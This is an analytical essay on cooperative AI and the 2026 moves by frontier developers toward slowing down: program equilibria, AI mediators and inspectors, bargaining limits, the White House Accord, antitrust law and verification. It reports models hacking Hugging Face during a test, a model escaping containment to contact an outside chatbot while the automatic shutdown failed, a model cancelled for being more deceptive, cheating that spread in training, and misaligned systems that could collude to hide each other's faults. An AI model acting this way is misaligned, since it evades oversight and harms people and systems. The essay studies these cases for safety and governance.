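Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues gave the field its name in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They proposed AI research that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, including work on tools for people, such as translation and reputation systems, and on AI agents that cooperate. They wanted a precise definition to keep the field distinct from "aligned" or "beneficial" AI. They also wanted more work on situations where interests partly conflict, since much research on cooperation deals with agents that share the same goals.

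Dafoe and colleagues list four main abilities that cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In one of their examples, a driver needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second driver might make room, but only if the first will keep moving across and not stay in the second driver's lane. The second driver has to understand what the first wants, and the first has to signal their intention and make a believable commitment to move on. An institution such as congestion pricing could help all the drivers. Countries preparing for a pandemic have a similar commitment problem, because each might promise to share medical supplies and then keep them when the crisis comes.

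AI could also make bargaining easy enough to be worthwhile. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two driverless cars that each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself, but 3 to each if both take it. The beach road is worth 2 to a car alone and nothing if both take it. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one took the beach road instead, their total would rise from 6 to 8. That car would lose a point, but any payment between 1 and 3 from the other would leave both better off. The cars could negotiate this in an instant, while their passengers would be unlikely to stop and do it themselves.

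Even aligned and competent AI agents need some arrangement for cooperating. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss from failing to cooperate can be arbitrarily large even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its operator and responds as well as possible to what the others do.

### Programs that read each other's code

The car on the motorway has to make its promise to pay believable. Software can do this in an unusual way, because one program can read another's code before deciding what to do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in 2004. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's code as input. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting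 a different one.

Tennenholtz's simplest example is a program now known as CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both firms in the original game submit CliqueBot, both are careful and each gets 3. If only firm B submits it, B's program chooses speed, and A gets at most 2. Mutual care is therefore an equilibrium, even though the firms play only once and nobody enforces a contract.

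CliqueBot is fragile, since one extra space in the code makes two otherwise identical programs defect. A program called FairBot avoids this by reasoning about the other program's behaviour. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates without a proof. But two FairBots seem to face an endless regress, because each must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

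They do cooperate, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove that *if* a certain statement is provable, *then* it is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each program then finds the proof and cooperates. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that a FairBot with a limited search also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

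Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in equilibrium, but cooperation isn't guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Even partial information about each other can help. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when the more successful programs spread through a population.

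Reading code has been harder in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

Language models may make it more practical for players to base their strategies on each other's programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the models as approximate interpreters that read another player's program and respond to it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents submitted Python programs for games that included a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and some of the programs analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. But analysing an opponent's code can also help a program exploit that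 opponent.

A frontier developer could publish a short program that governs its side of an agreement, but its rivals would need evidence that the developer will run that program and not override it. Rivals could learn much less from reading the billions of weights in the developer's main AI system than from reading the short program. This is one reason Critch rated interpretability so highly.

Greater intelligence might not produce cooperation unless parties have some means of commitment. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark of four such means: repeated play, reputation, outside mediators and binding contracts. In the benchmark, models with stronger reasoning defected more readily in one-shot games. We should expect this in the original two-firm game, where a better reasoner sees sooner that speed is always the better choice.

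### Mediators and inspectors

An AI system can also act as a neutral third party. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) assigned people in a dispute to an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the novices at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested significantly more trade-offs, in which each side gives way on something that matters less to it. This may have helped people reach better deals when the dispute left room for such trade-offs, but the result was only marginally significant.

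*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that prepares the parties for mediation. It can talk privately with all of them at the same time, and it writes a report for human oversight. Its developers compared it with a human mediator in a conflict between roommates. They paid particular attention to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A mediator that privately agreed with each party could make both less willing to compromise.

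These experiments suggest that current systems can already do some of a mediator's work. They provide little evidence about a race between AI companies, because those companies can afford expert negotiators and their main difficulty may be a lack of trust.

AI inspectors could do more to help companies trust each other. Suppose two companies agree to run certain safety tests before releasing any model, but neither wants the other to see its records. They could put an AI inspector on a sealed computer, give it both sets of records, and allow it to report only whether each company had kept the agreement. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so the companies would have to limit the number of questions. They could then erase the inspector, whereas a person would remember the secrets. The blog post *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* mentions other tools, including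 cryptographic proofs of what code an AI agent is running, deposits that the agent would lose by breaking a deal, and complete logs of its actions and written reasoning.

An inspector of this kind has to be loyal to the agreement and not to either company. If company A trained it, company B would worry that it was secretly loyal to A. Methods for detecting secret loyalties would therefore help the companies cooperate, and help each one trust its own systems. States that wanted to verify a pause would need even stronger assurances.

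### When a loyal negotiator loses the deal

Even with perfect commitment and monitoring, it would still be a problem that each side knows things the other doesn't. Suppose company B wants to pay company A to delay a release by a month. The delay would cost A an amount *s* and be worth *b* to B. Each company knows only its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both can gain from a deal whenever *b* is greater than *s*.

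This has the same structure as a sale between one seller and one buyer. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal in a case like this if either side can refuse to take part and nobody subsidises them. The result holds however clever the procedure is, even if a computer runs it.

The problem arises because a loyal negotiator has reason to exaggerate. Suppose both companies name a price at the same time and split the difference if B's offer is at least as high as A's demand. Let *s* be what the delay costs A and *b* what it is worth to B. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, A's negotiator demands ⅔*s* + ¼ and B's offers ⅔*b* + 1/12. If *s* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.7, A demands about 0.58 and B offers 0.55. The deal fails, although a price of 0.6 would have left both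 better off. Neither negotiator made a mistake or disobeyed its company. A more honest offer from B would have saved this deal, but offering that way would make B pay more than it needed to in others.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, whatever the rules, the average gap between *b* and *s* in completed deals must be at least ½. If the companies made every worthwhile deal, the average gap would be only ⅓, so some worthwhile deals must fail. If they make a deal only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least *d*, the average gap is (1 + 2*d*)/3, which reaches ½ when *d* is ¼. The best possible procedure therefore completes a deal only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least ¼, and the split-the-difference game above does this.

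According to the figures in Crawford's *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2015), the companies make a deal 9/32 of the time, compared with ½ if they made every worthwhile one, and their expected joint gain is 9/64 out of a possible 1/6. They miss about 44% of worthwhile deals but only about 16% of the possible gains, because the deals they miss are the least valuable ones.

Other beliefs about *b* and *s* can make the loss larger, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that in some cases it captures barely more than half. An outsider could make every deal in the example above go through, but this would take an average subsidy of 1/6, as much as all the deals are worth.

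Better strategic reasoning would not necessarily help. Crawford considers negotiators who misjudge each other in the split-the-difference game. Those who expect the other side to name a random price are too aggressive, and reach a deal only one-eighth of the time. Those who expect to meet such an aggressive opponent are more accommodating, and reach a deal about a third of the time, which is more often than negotiators with perfectly accurate expectations do.

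AI systems might escape the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem by violating a different assumption, that neither side can prove what its figure is. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study agents that can commit to disclosing private information on certain conditions, such as how the other side will respond. They prove that under some circumstances such agents can reach fully efficient outcomes without a mediator. In the failed deal, the two negotiators could commit to splitting the difference, then reveal 0.5 and 0.7 to each other and settle on 0.6.

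But an honest negotiator can only disclose the information it has. If company A falsely told its own system that the delay would cost 0.65, the system would sincerely pass that figure on. A could make its claim more believable by giving the system access to the company's accounts and plans, but A might refuse for the same reason it lied.

The theorem also applies only if a deal might not be worthwhile. If everybody knew that the delay would cost A at most 0.5 and was worth at least 0.6 to B, the companies could fix the price at 0.55 and always agree. Similarly, if the leaders of two countries both know that continuing a race would probably kill them, private information about exactly what each would lose by stopping need not prevent an agreement. It is a more serious obstacle when they disagree about whether the danger is real. Carl Shulman expects aligned advisers to warn governments of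 an approaching catastrophe, and forecasts that both sides trusted could resolve that disagreement.

### Help that arrives after the race

Kosoy's argument starts from a world in which people have already solved alignment. But companies are racing to build powerful systems before that happens, and Shulman expected the more important coordination problems to arise in this earlier period. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% before good AI negotiators exist, and another 20% afterwards if the world avoids catastrophe until then, the total risk is 36%. Negotiators that removed all of the later risk would still leave the earlier 20%.

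Kosoy recognised part of this problem. She suspected that alignment would always put a system at some disadvantage, and that aligned systems would therefore need a significant head start over unaligned ones. Somebody would have to secure that head start, by agreement or by outpacing competitors, before the aligned systems could take over the bargaining.

AI systems less powerful than superintelligence could help companies coordinate earlier, by drafting contracts, comparing proposals or inspecting a rival's test records. How much this helps depends on whether AI improves people's ability to coordinate faster than it increases the danger.

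Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, worries that aligned AI systems won't help people coordinate quickly enough. He imagines systems that are aligned and roughly as capable as people, but much better at speeding up research on AI capabilities than the work that keeps those capabilities safe. That work includes aligning the next generation of systems and finding ways for people, and AI systems loyal to different people, to coordinate. Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times faster and work on coordination twice as fast. Five years of progress in capabilities would then take six months, while coordination would advance by only one year and end up four years further behind.

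There are good reasons to expect a gap like this. A computer can test a new program within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a treaty works. Trivedi and colleagues argue that institutions may need months or years to adapt to changes that AI developers can make in days. They add that an arrangement works only while the people involved accept it as legitimate. Two AI negotiators might settle the terms of a treaty in an hour, but the governments would still have to persuade legislators and voters.

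The gap also depends on what operators ask their systems to do. A company could assign half its AI researchers to work on coordination, but in a race it would fall behind a rival that assigned all of them to capabilities. Choosing what to research is then another collective action problem, and a loyal system will work on whatever its company chooses. One reply to Dai pointed to cooperative AI as a deliberate attempt to speed up the slower side. Dai suggested research on making AI systems better at philosophy, because he thinks many of humanity's worst mistakes come from bad values and ideas.

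### When operators want to win

Another commenter disagreed with Dai, arguing that people fight when they believe they are competing for limited resources, so the remedy is to find solutions that benefit both sides or to make everyone richer. AI negotiators might be very good at that. Dai replied that many wars are at least as much about nationalism, religion or other ideologies. Europe had expanded its trade with Russia partly to keep the peace, and Russia still invaded Ukraine. A war over Taiwan would destroy trade that benefits China, Taiwan and the United States, yet Dai thought the risk of war was higher than in 1980, when there was much less trade to lose. The commenter conceded that prosperity does not guarantee peace, but still thought that poverty and insecurity make people more extreme.

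Intense rivalry can leave firms with nothing to negotiate about. Suppose each firm in the original game subtracts *k* times its rival's points from its own. Mutual care is then worth 3(1 − *k*) to each firm and mutual speed 2(1 − *k*), so the gain from an agreement is 1 − *k*. This gain shrinks as the rivalry becomes more bitter, and disappears when *k* is 1 and each firm cares only about being ahead. A loyal negotiator would then correctly report that no deal could make both firms happier. People are rarely that spiteful, but the calculation shows why better bargaining helps less as hostility grows.

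Operators can also use the tools of cooperation against each other. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some of these abilities are closely related to coercion, and that groups can use them to exclude outsiders. A device that makes promises believable usually makes threats believable too. In Critch's flash war, two countries committed to automatic retaliation, and both commitments worked as intended.

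### Would cooperative systems be aligned?

Some people have made the opposite claim, that progress on coordination would lead AI systems to solve alignment. They argue that to make full use of other agents, a very capable system would have to find out which of them shared its aims and ensure that its own subagents stayed loyal. They think this would require it to solve the open problems of alignment.

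*Solving coordination won't solve alignment* disputes this by distinguishing coordination from alignment. Alignment researchers have to work out how to shape what a new mind wants and how to oversee a mind more capable than their own. A system that delegates tasks to copies of itself faces neither problem, because the copies already exist and are no smarter than it is, so it can rely on ordinary supervision. Independent systems can cooperate through reputation, contracts and technical checks, much as people with conflicting aims cooperate without a deep theory of human values.

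This may be too optimistic about copies, because an AI reviewer did not reliably stop cheating from spreading among Vaid's agents. But the main point still holds, since managing such a team better would not show us how to give a new system the right goals.

The post allows one exception, which is that a system building a successor smarter than itself faces the same alignment problem people do. Even then, it would have a reason to solve the problem only if it had lasting goals it wanted the successor to share. An obedient system might build the successor on request without caring what the successor wanted. The post suggests, with little confidence, that systems that don't guard their own goals are at least as likely as those that do.

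AI systems can cooperate perfectly and still fail the people they serve. Suppose the two driverless cars learn to divide the roads perfectly according to speed and comfort, but one of the passengers on the motorway wanted to see the sea. The cars have cooperated well in pursuit of the wrong goal. In the framework of Sourbut and colleagues, agents that cooperate perfectly achieve the best result for themselves, but they achieve the best result for their operators only if each agent is also aligned with its own operator.

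Cooperation between misaligned systems could be worse than no cooperation. Two systems that hide their faults could read each other's code and prove that neither would report the other, just as two FairBots prove that both will cooperate. Agreements among people are more useful for alignment because they can give researchers time to find such faults before companies deploy the systems.

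## Can developers and governments agree to slow down?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no company could be confident the others would follow.

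In 2026 leading companies began calling for restraint themselves, and two of them slowed down. The value of each event as evidence depends largely on what the company gave up. A company gives up very little by making a statement. One that delays a model while its rivals carry on is probably sincere, but its rivals may not be willing to do the same. Similar delays by rivals would be more encouraging, and an agreement among them on a limit that outsiders could check would be the most encouraging. By early December companies had made many statements and accepted several delays that required sacrifice, but they had reached no verified agreement to slow down.

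### What people signed

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

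In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Support was stronger among senior researchers. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was far too mild. He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about its safety. thezvi thinks the letter needed mild wording to get so many signatures, since it let people sign without agreeing on the size of the danger or on whether the time to act had come. The letter is therefore weak evidence that the signatories would agree on a particular limit.

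On 12 September Amodei called for the slowdown to begin. He proposed that each frontier developer admit outside evaluators and give them the same sort of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Those governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not anyone else did.

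Leaders of three rival companies backed Dario Amodei within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

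Those details could be hard to settle. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Hassabis wants an industry-wide standards body to test models before release, while Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models. A company might accept an independent tester but refuse to show an unreleased model to its closest rival.

### What the White House Accord requires

President Trump resisted new safety rules, partly because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. On 29 September, however, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general.)

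IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have controls that stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team must check that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator must also assess them, and a board committee must oversee the process. The companies also promise to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

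The Accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. It has no legal force, although the text allows that governments might later turn its measures into law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

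The Accord describes every company as "responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company that kept its promises might well produce better-aligned systems, but it would have as much reason to hurry as before. The Accord could still make a later slowdown easier by providing outside auditors and a place to discuss standards, which companies would need if they wanted to slow down.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

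OpenAI began delaying model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. The Chinese journalist 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

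On 20 September another OpenAI model got out of a restricted training environment. While trying to answer a research question, it found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

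OpenAI then paused training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until it could test its fixes. It abandoned the run that had escaped and planned to start again. A few days later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did poorly on alignment tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, recorded the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. Supporters of a slowdown hope for this sort of result, though the extra time may not have caused the improvement.

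Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, postponing pretraining of its next model from November until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

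According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If rivals kept moving at the same speed, six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American company and 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

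The immediate sacrifice was smaller, because Anthropic continued its small-scale research and had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

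Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for why they slowed down. 刘 mentions that some online commenters suspect a "safety pause" could become an excuse for a disappointing training run. From outside, the two would look much the same. The cancelled release is more convincing than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product and had to admit that its alignment had got worse.

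### Did their rivals follow?

The clearest case of one company matching another came when Altman promised to admit outside evaluators on the same day that Amodei did. Both companies later slowed down, but at different times and mostly for their own reasons, and neither made its delay conditional on the other's.

Even so, the delays are hard to explain if the companies were in the original two-firm game. One explanation is that unreliable models had made moving fast harmful to the company itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents in the July incident compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The company then faced a Senate investigation. A purely selfish firm could have good reason to stop and fix such a problem, but that reason would disappear once the firm could protect itself, even if other people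 were still in danger.

Google did not visibly slow down. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google might have delayed internal work without announcing it, but its rivals could hardly rely on that. Musk kept competing too, despite his endorsement. In November, he predicted that xAI's Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK.

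Berkowitz found no similar change in attitude in China. The only step between governments was modest. Amodei credits the White House with moves to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help prevent a misunderstanding like the one in Critch's flash war scenario, but it would not slow AI development.

### A waiting period or a ceiling?

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Frontier developers would have to assess risks when they start training a model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would have a legal right to access similar to that of employees. Developers could not use a model that was significantly more capable than earlier ones to help improve the next generation for about 60 to 90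 days. Authorities could stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards were too weak for its capabilities.

The waiting period is a response to the amount of AI research that AI systems now do. According to a University of Cambridge paper cited by PYMNTS, the share of Anthropic's research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version of the waiting period, with an exception for safety and security work.

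A required waiting period before a new model can help build its successor matters more as AI research gets faster. Suppose a model takes 120 days to build its successor and can't start until the waiting period ends. The developer would get about 3 generations a year without the rule, 2.7 with a 14-day wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, those numbers would rise to about 36, 15 and just under 4. The real effect of the rule would be smaller because older models could keep working in the meantime, but the longer wait would still give people time to study each new model before it helped design another.

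On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling on AI ability that could rise over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the model improves to one in five.

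Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model better at them without making it better at predicting text. The last objection is especially serious because models often learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, so a badly chosen limit could make alignment worse.

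Kaplan's criticism also creates a difficulty for Amodei. Amodei's waiting period applies to models that are significantly more capable, and his fifth principle sets safeguards according to capability, so a regulator would still need a way to measure capability. The two companies agree that dangerous progress should depend on evidence of safety, but they haven't agreed on how to measure the progress or who should judge the evidence.

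thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's principles but doubts that they would have much force. A company could satisfy a requirement to publish risk assessments with a document written mainly for the regulator, and he accuses Anthropic of having already written one safety framework for California law and another for real use. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states getting ahead would not apply to such a pause, but his belief that companies can build AI safely still would.

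Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar saying that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". A ban would give companies less room to argue that each new model is safe enough, but officials would still have to measure when a model was approaching the forbidden level.

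### What an inspector would have to detect

Each kind of promise needs a different kind of inspection.

| Promise | What an inspector must find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a large training run | Whether enough chips are working on a new model, at any site | The developer could use a site it had not declared |
| Keep a new model out of capability research for a fixed period | What the model is doing inside the company | Permitted safety research can look much like forbidden research |
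| Stay below a limit on capability | How capable the strongest internal model is | The developer could hide that model or game the test |
| Maintain adequate safeguards | Whether the safeguards work under pressure | Nobody may have discovered the important failures yet |

Embedded evaluators are the most practical method that companies have started to use. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, and could talk to staff and inspect training as it happened. A company would find it much harder to lie about a delay than if it only published a report at the end.

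Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi thinks neither it nor OpenAI has given them everything "employee-like access" implies. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and full access is expensive and inconvenient. An evaluator who can't see the most sensitive projects may be unable to rule out a breach where it would benefit the company most.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that evaluators' access will remain voluntary and under company control until companies publish firm commitments. She adds that regulators need scientifically valid tests. Even an inspector with complete access couldn't certify that a model was safe if nobody knew how to test for the relevant kind of misalignment.

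In OpenAI's September escape, the company's monitoring system quickly detected an agent doing something forbidden. Records from a similar system could help an evaluator check how a company was using a new model during a waiting period, but they would be incomplete if the company ran some work outside the monitored system. An agreement with China would also require a way to look for undeclared work in another country, and no company has yet given evaluators one.

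### Would a joint pause be legal?

Even a perfectly verified agreement between American companies to slow down might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between businesses "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output, whatever their purpose. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

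Courts might not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who had never bought their products. Even so, a company's lawyers may not want to risk years of litigation and triple damages.

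The companies' legal risk depends on the design of the agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but its rivals have little assurance that it will. A formal agreement gives them more assurance but carries the most legal risk. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses.

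Unfortunately, commitments, notifications, verification and penalties would all be evidence in an antitrust case that the companies had an agreement. In the original two-firm game, an expected antitrust penalty of more than 1 point for each firm would cancel the gain from agreeing on care. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's plan has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

Congress could solve the antitrust problem by ordering companies to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near future. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. Altman says companies don't have to wait for an exemption before they improve safety. He is right about a company that acts alone,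 but that isn't much help to one that will slow down only if its rivals do.

Some critics think antitrust law should remain an obstacle to such an agreement. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few powerful companies in one country write the rules under an antitrust waiver. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam adds that large companies can afford the lawyers that complicated rules require, and that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. An agreement that forced every company to slow down could protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

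David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to show they were sincere by slowing down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, the whole campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. They have since delayed models at their own expense, which meets at least part of his challenge. But a company can sincerely worry about safety and still prefer rules that suit it, so sincerity doesn't answer Gomez's objection. A law that set the limits in public, with independent evaluators and no general waiver, would come closer to answering it.

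### How much would China have to do?

Sacks and others also argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks democratic countries can safely slow down only by as much as their lead, unless authoritarian states slow down too. If the lead is six months, two successive 90-day delays would use up nearly all of it. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger in practice and that the United States has other ways to restrain China, including the tighter chip controls that Amodei also supports.

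Amodei has in mind a series of agreements, from easier to harder. The Los Angeles Times reports that he would start with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Countries might then agree to test models before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder, and a general slowdown or pause would be hardest. He thinks each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and he compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

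The comparison makes sense if both countries believe that very fast progress endangers them. It works less well if one sees AI as a contest with a single winner, as Trump did when he signed the Accord and predicted that there would probably be no second place. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" in today's world. The delays of 2026 provide little evidence on whether she is right, because none was an offer that China could accept or refuse.

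### Did misbehaving models bring people together?

Companies were worried before the most serious incidents became public. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The July letter was about the speed of automated research and did not mention hacking.

But the incidents seem to have turned worry into action. Altman told reporters that the July breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company's September pause followed another escape. Amodei gave the July attack and faster progress as his two main reasons for supporting a slowdown. The Accord specifically mentions models that hack into other systems. Anthropic's November delay is a partial exception,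 since the company said no particular incident had caused it.

Other pressures were growing at the same time. Two Anthropic researchers had resigned with public warnings, and legislators were calling for action shortly before an election. Berkowitz suggests that supporting a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The incidents probably added to that pressure, so it's difficult to separate the effects of the two.

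Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to saying that the models in the July attack had gone "rogue", because OpenAI had told them to do as well as possible on a hacking test and given them the tools (Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). She blames a faulty reward function and the limits of the environment that was supposed to contain the models. Her account makes the incident sound more like an engineering failure than a rebellion, but a reward that teaches a model to pursue a score in ways nobody wanted is also a standard example of misalignment.

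Visible misalignment can therefore make coordination easier, because it gives rivals the same evidence and gives each company a selfish reason to be careful. In the original two-firm game, an expected loss of 1.5 points from incidents would work like a fine on a fast firm, so both firms would be careful without any agreement. If better alignment cut the expected loss to 0.5, both would race again.

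Alignment research can encourage developers to move faster. That is fine if the research also removes the danger to everyone else, but not if it only stops models from embarrassing their developers. Research that exposes hidden faults instead gives companies and governments a reason to slow down before those faults cause an incident. But rivals and governments can respond only to evidence they can see. According to *Axios* (2026), researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in September, and the companies had not disclosed a large share of them.
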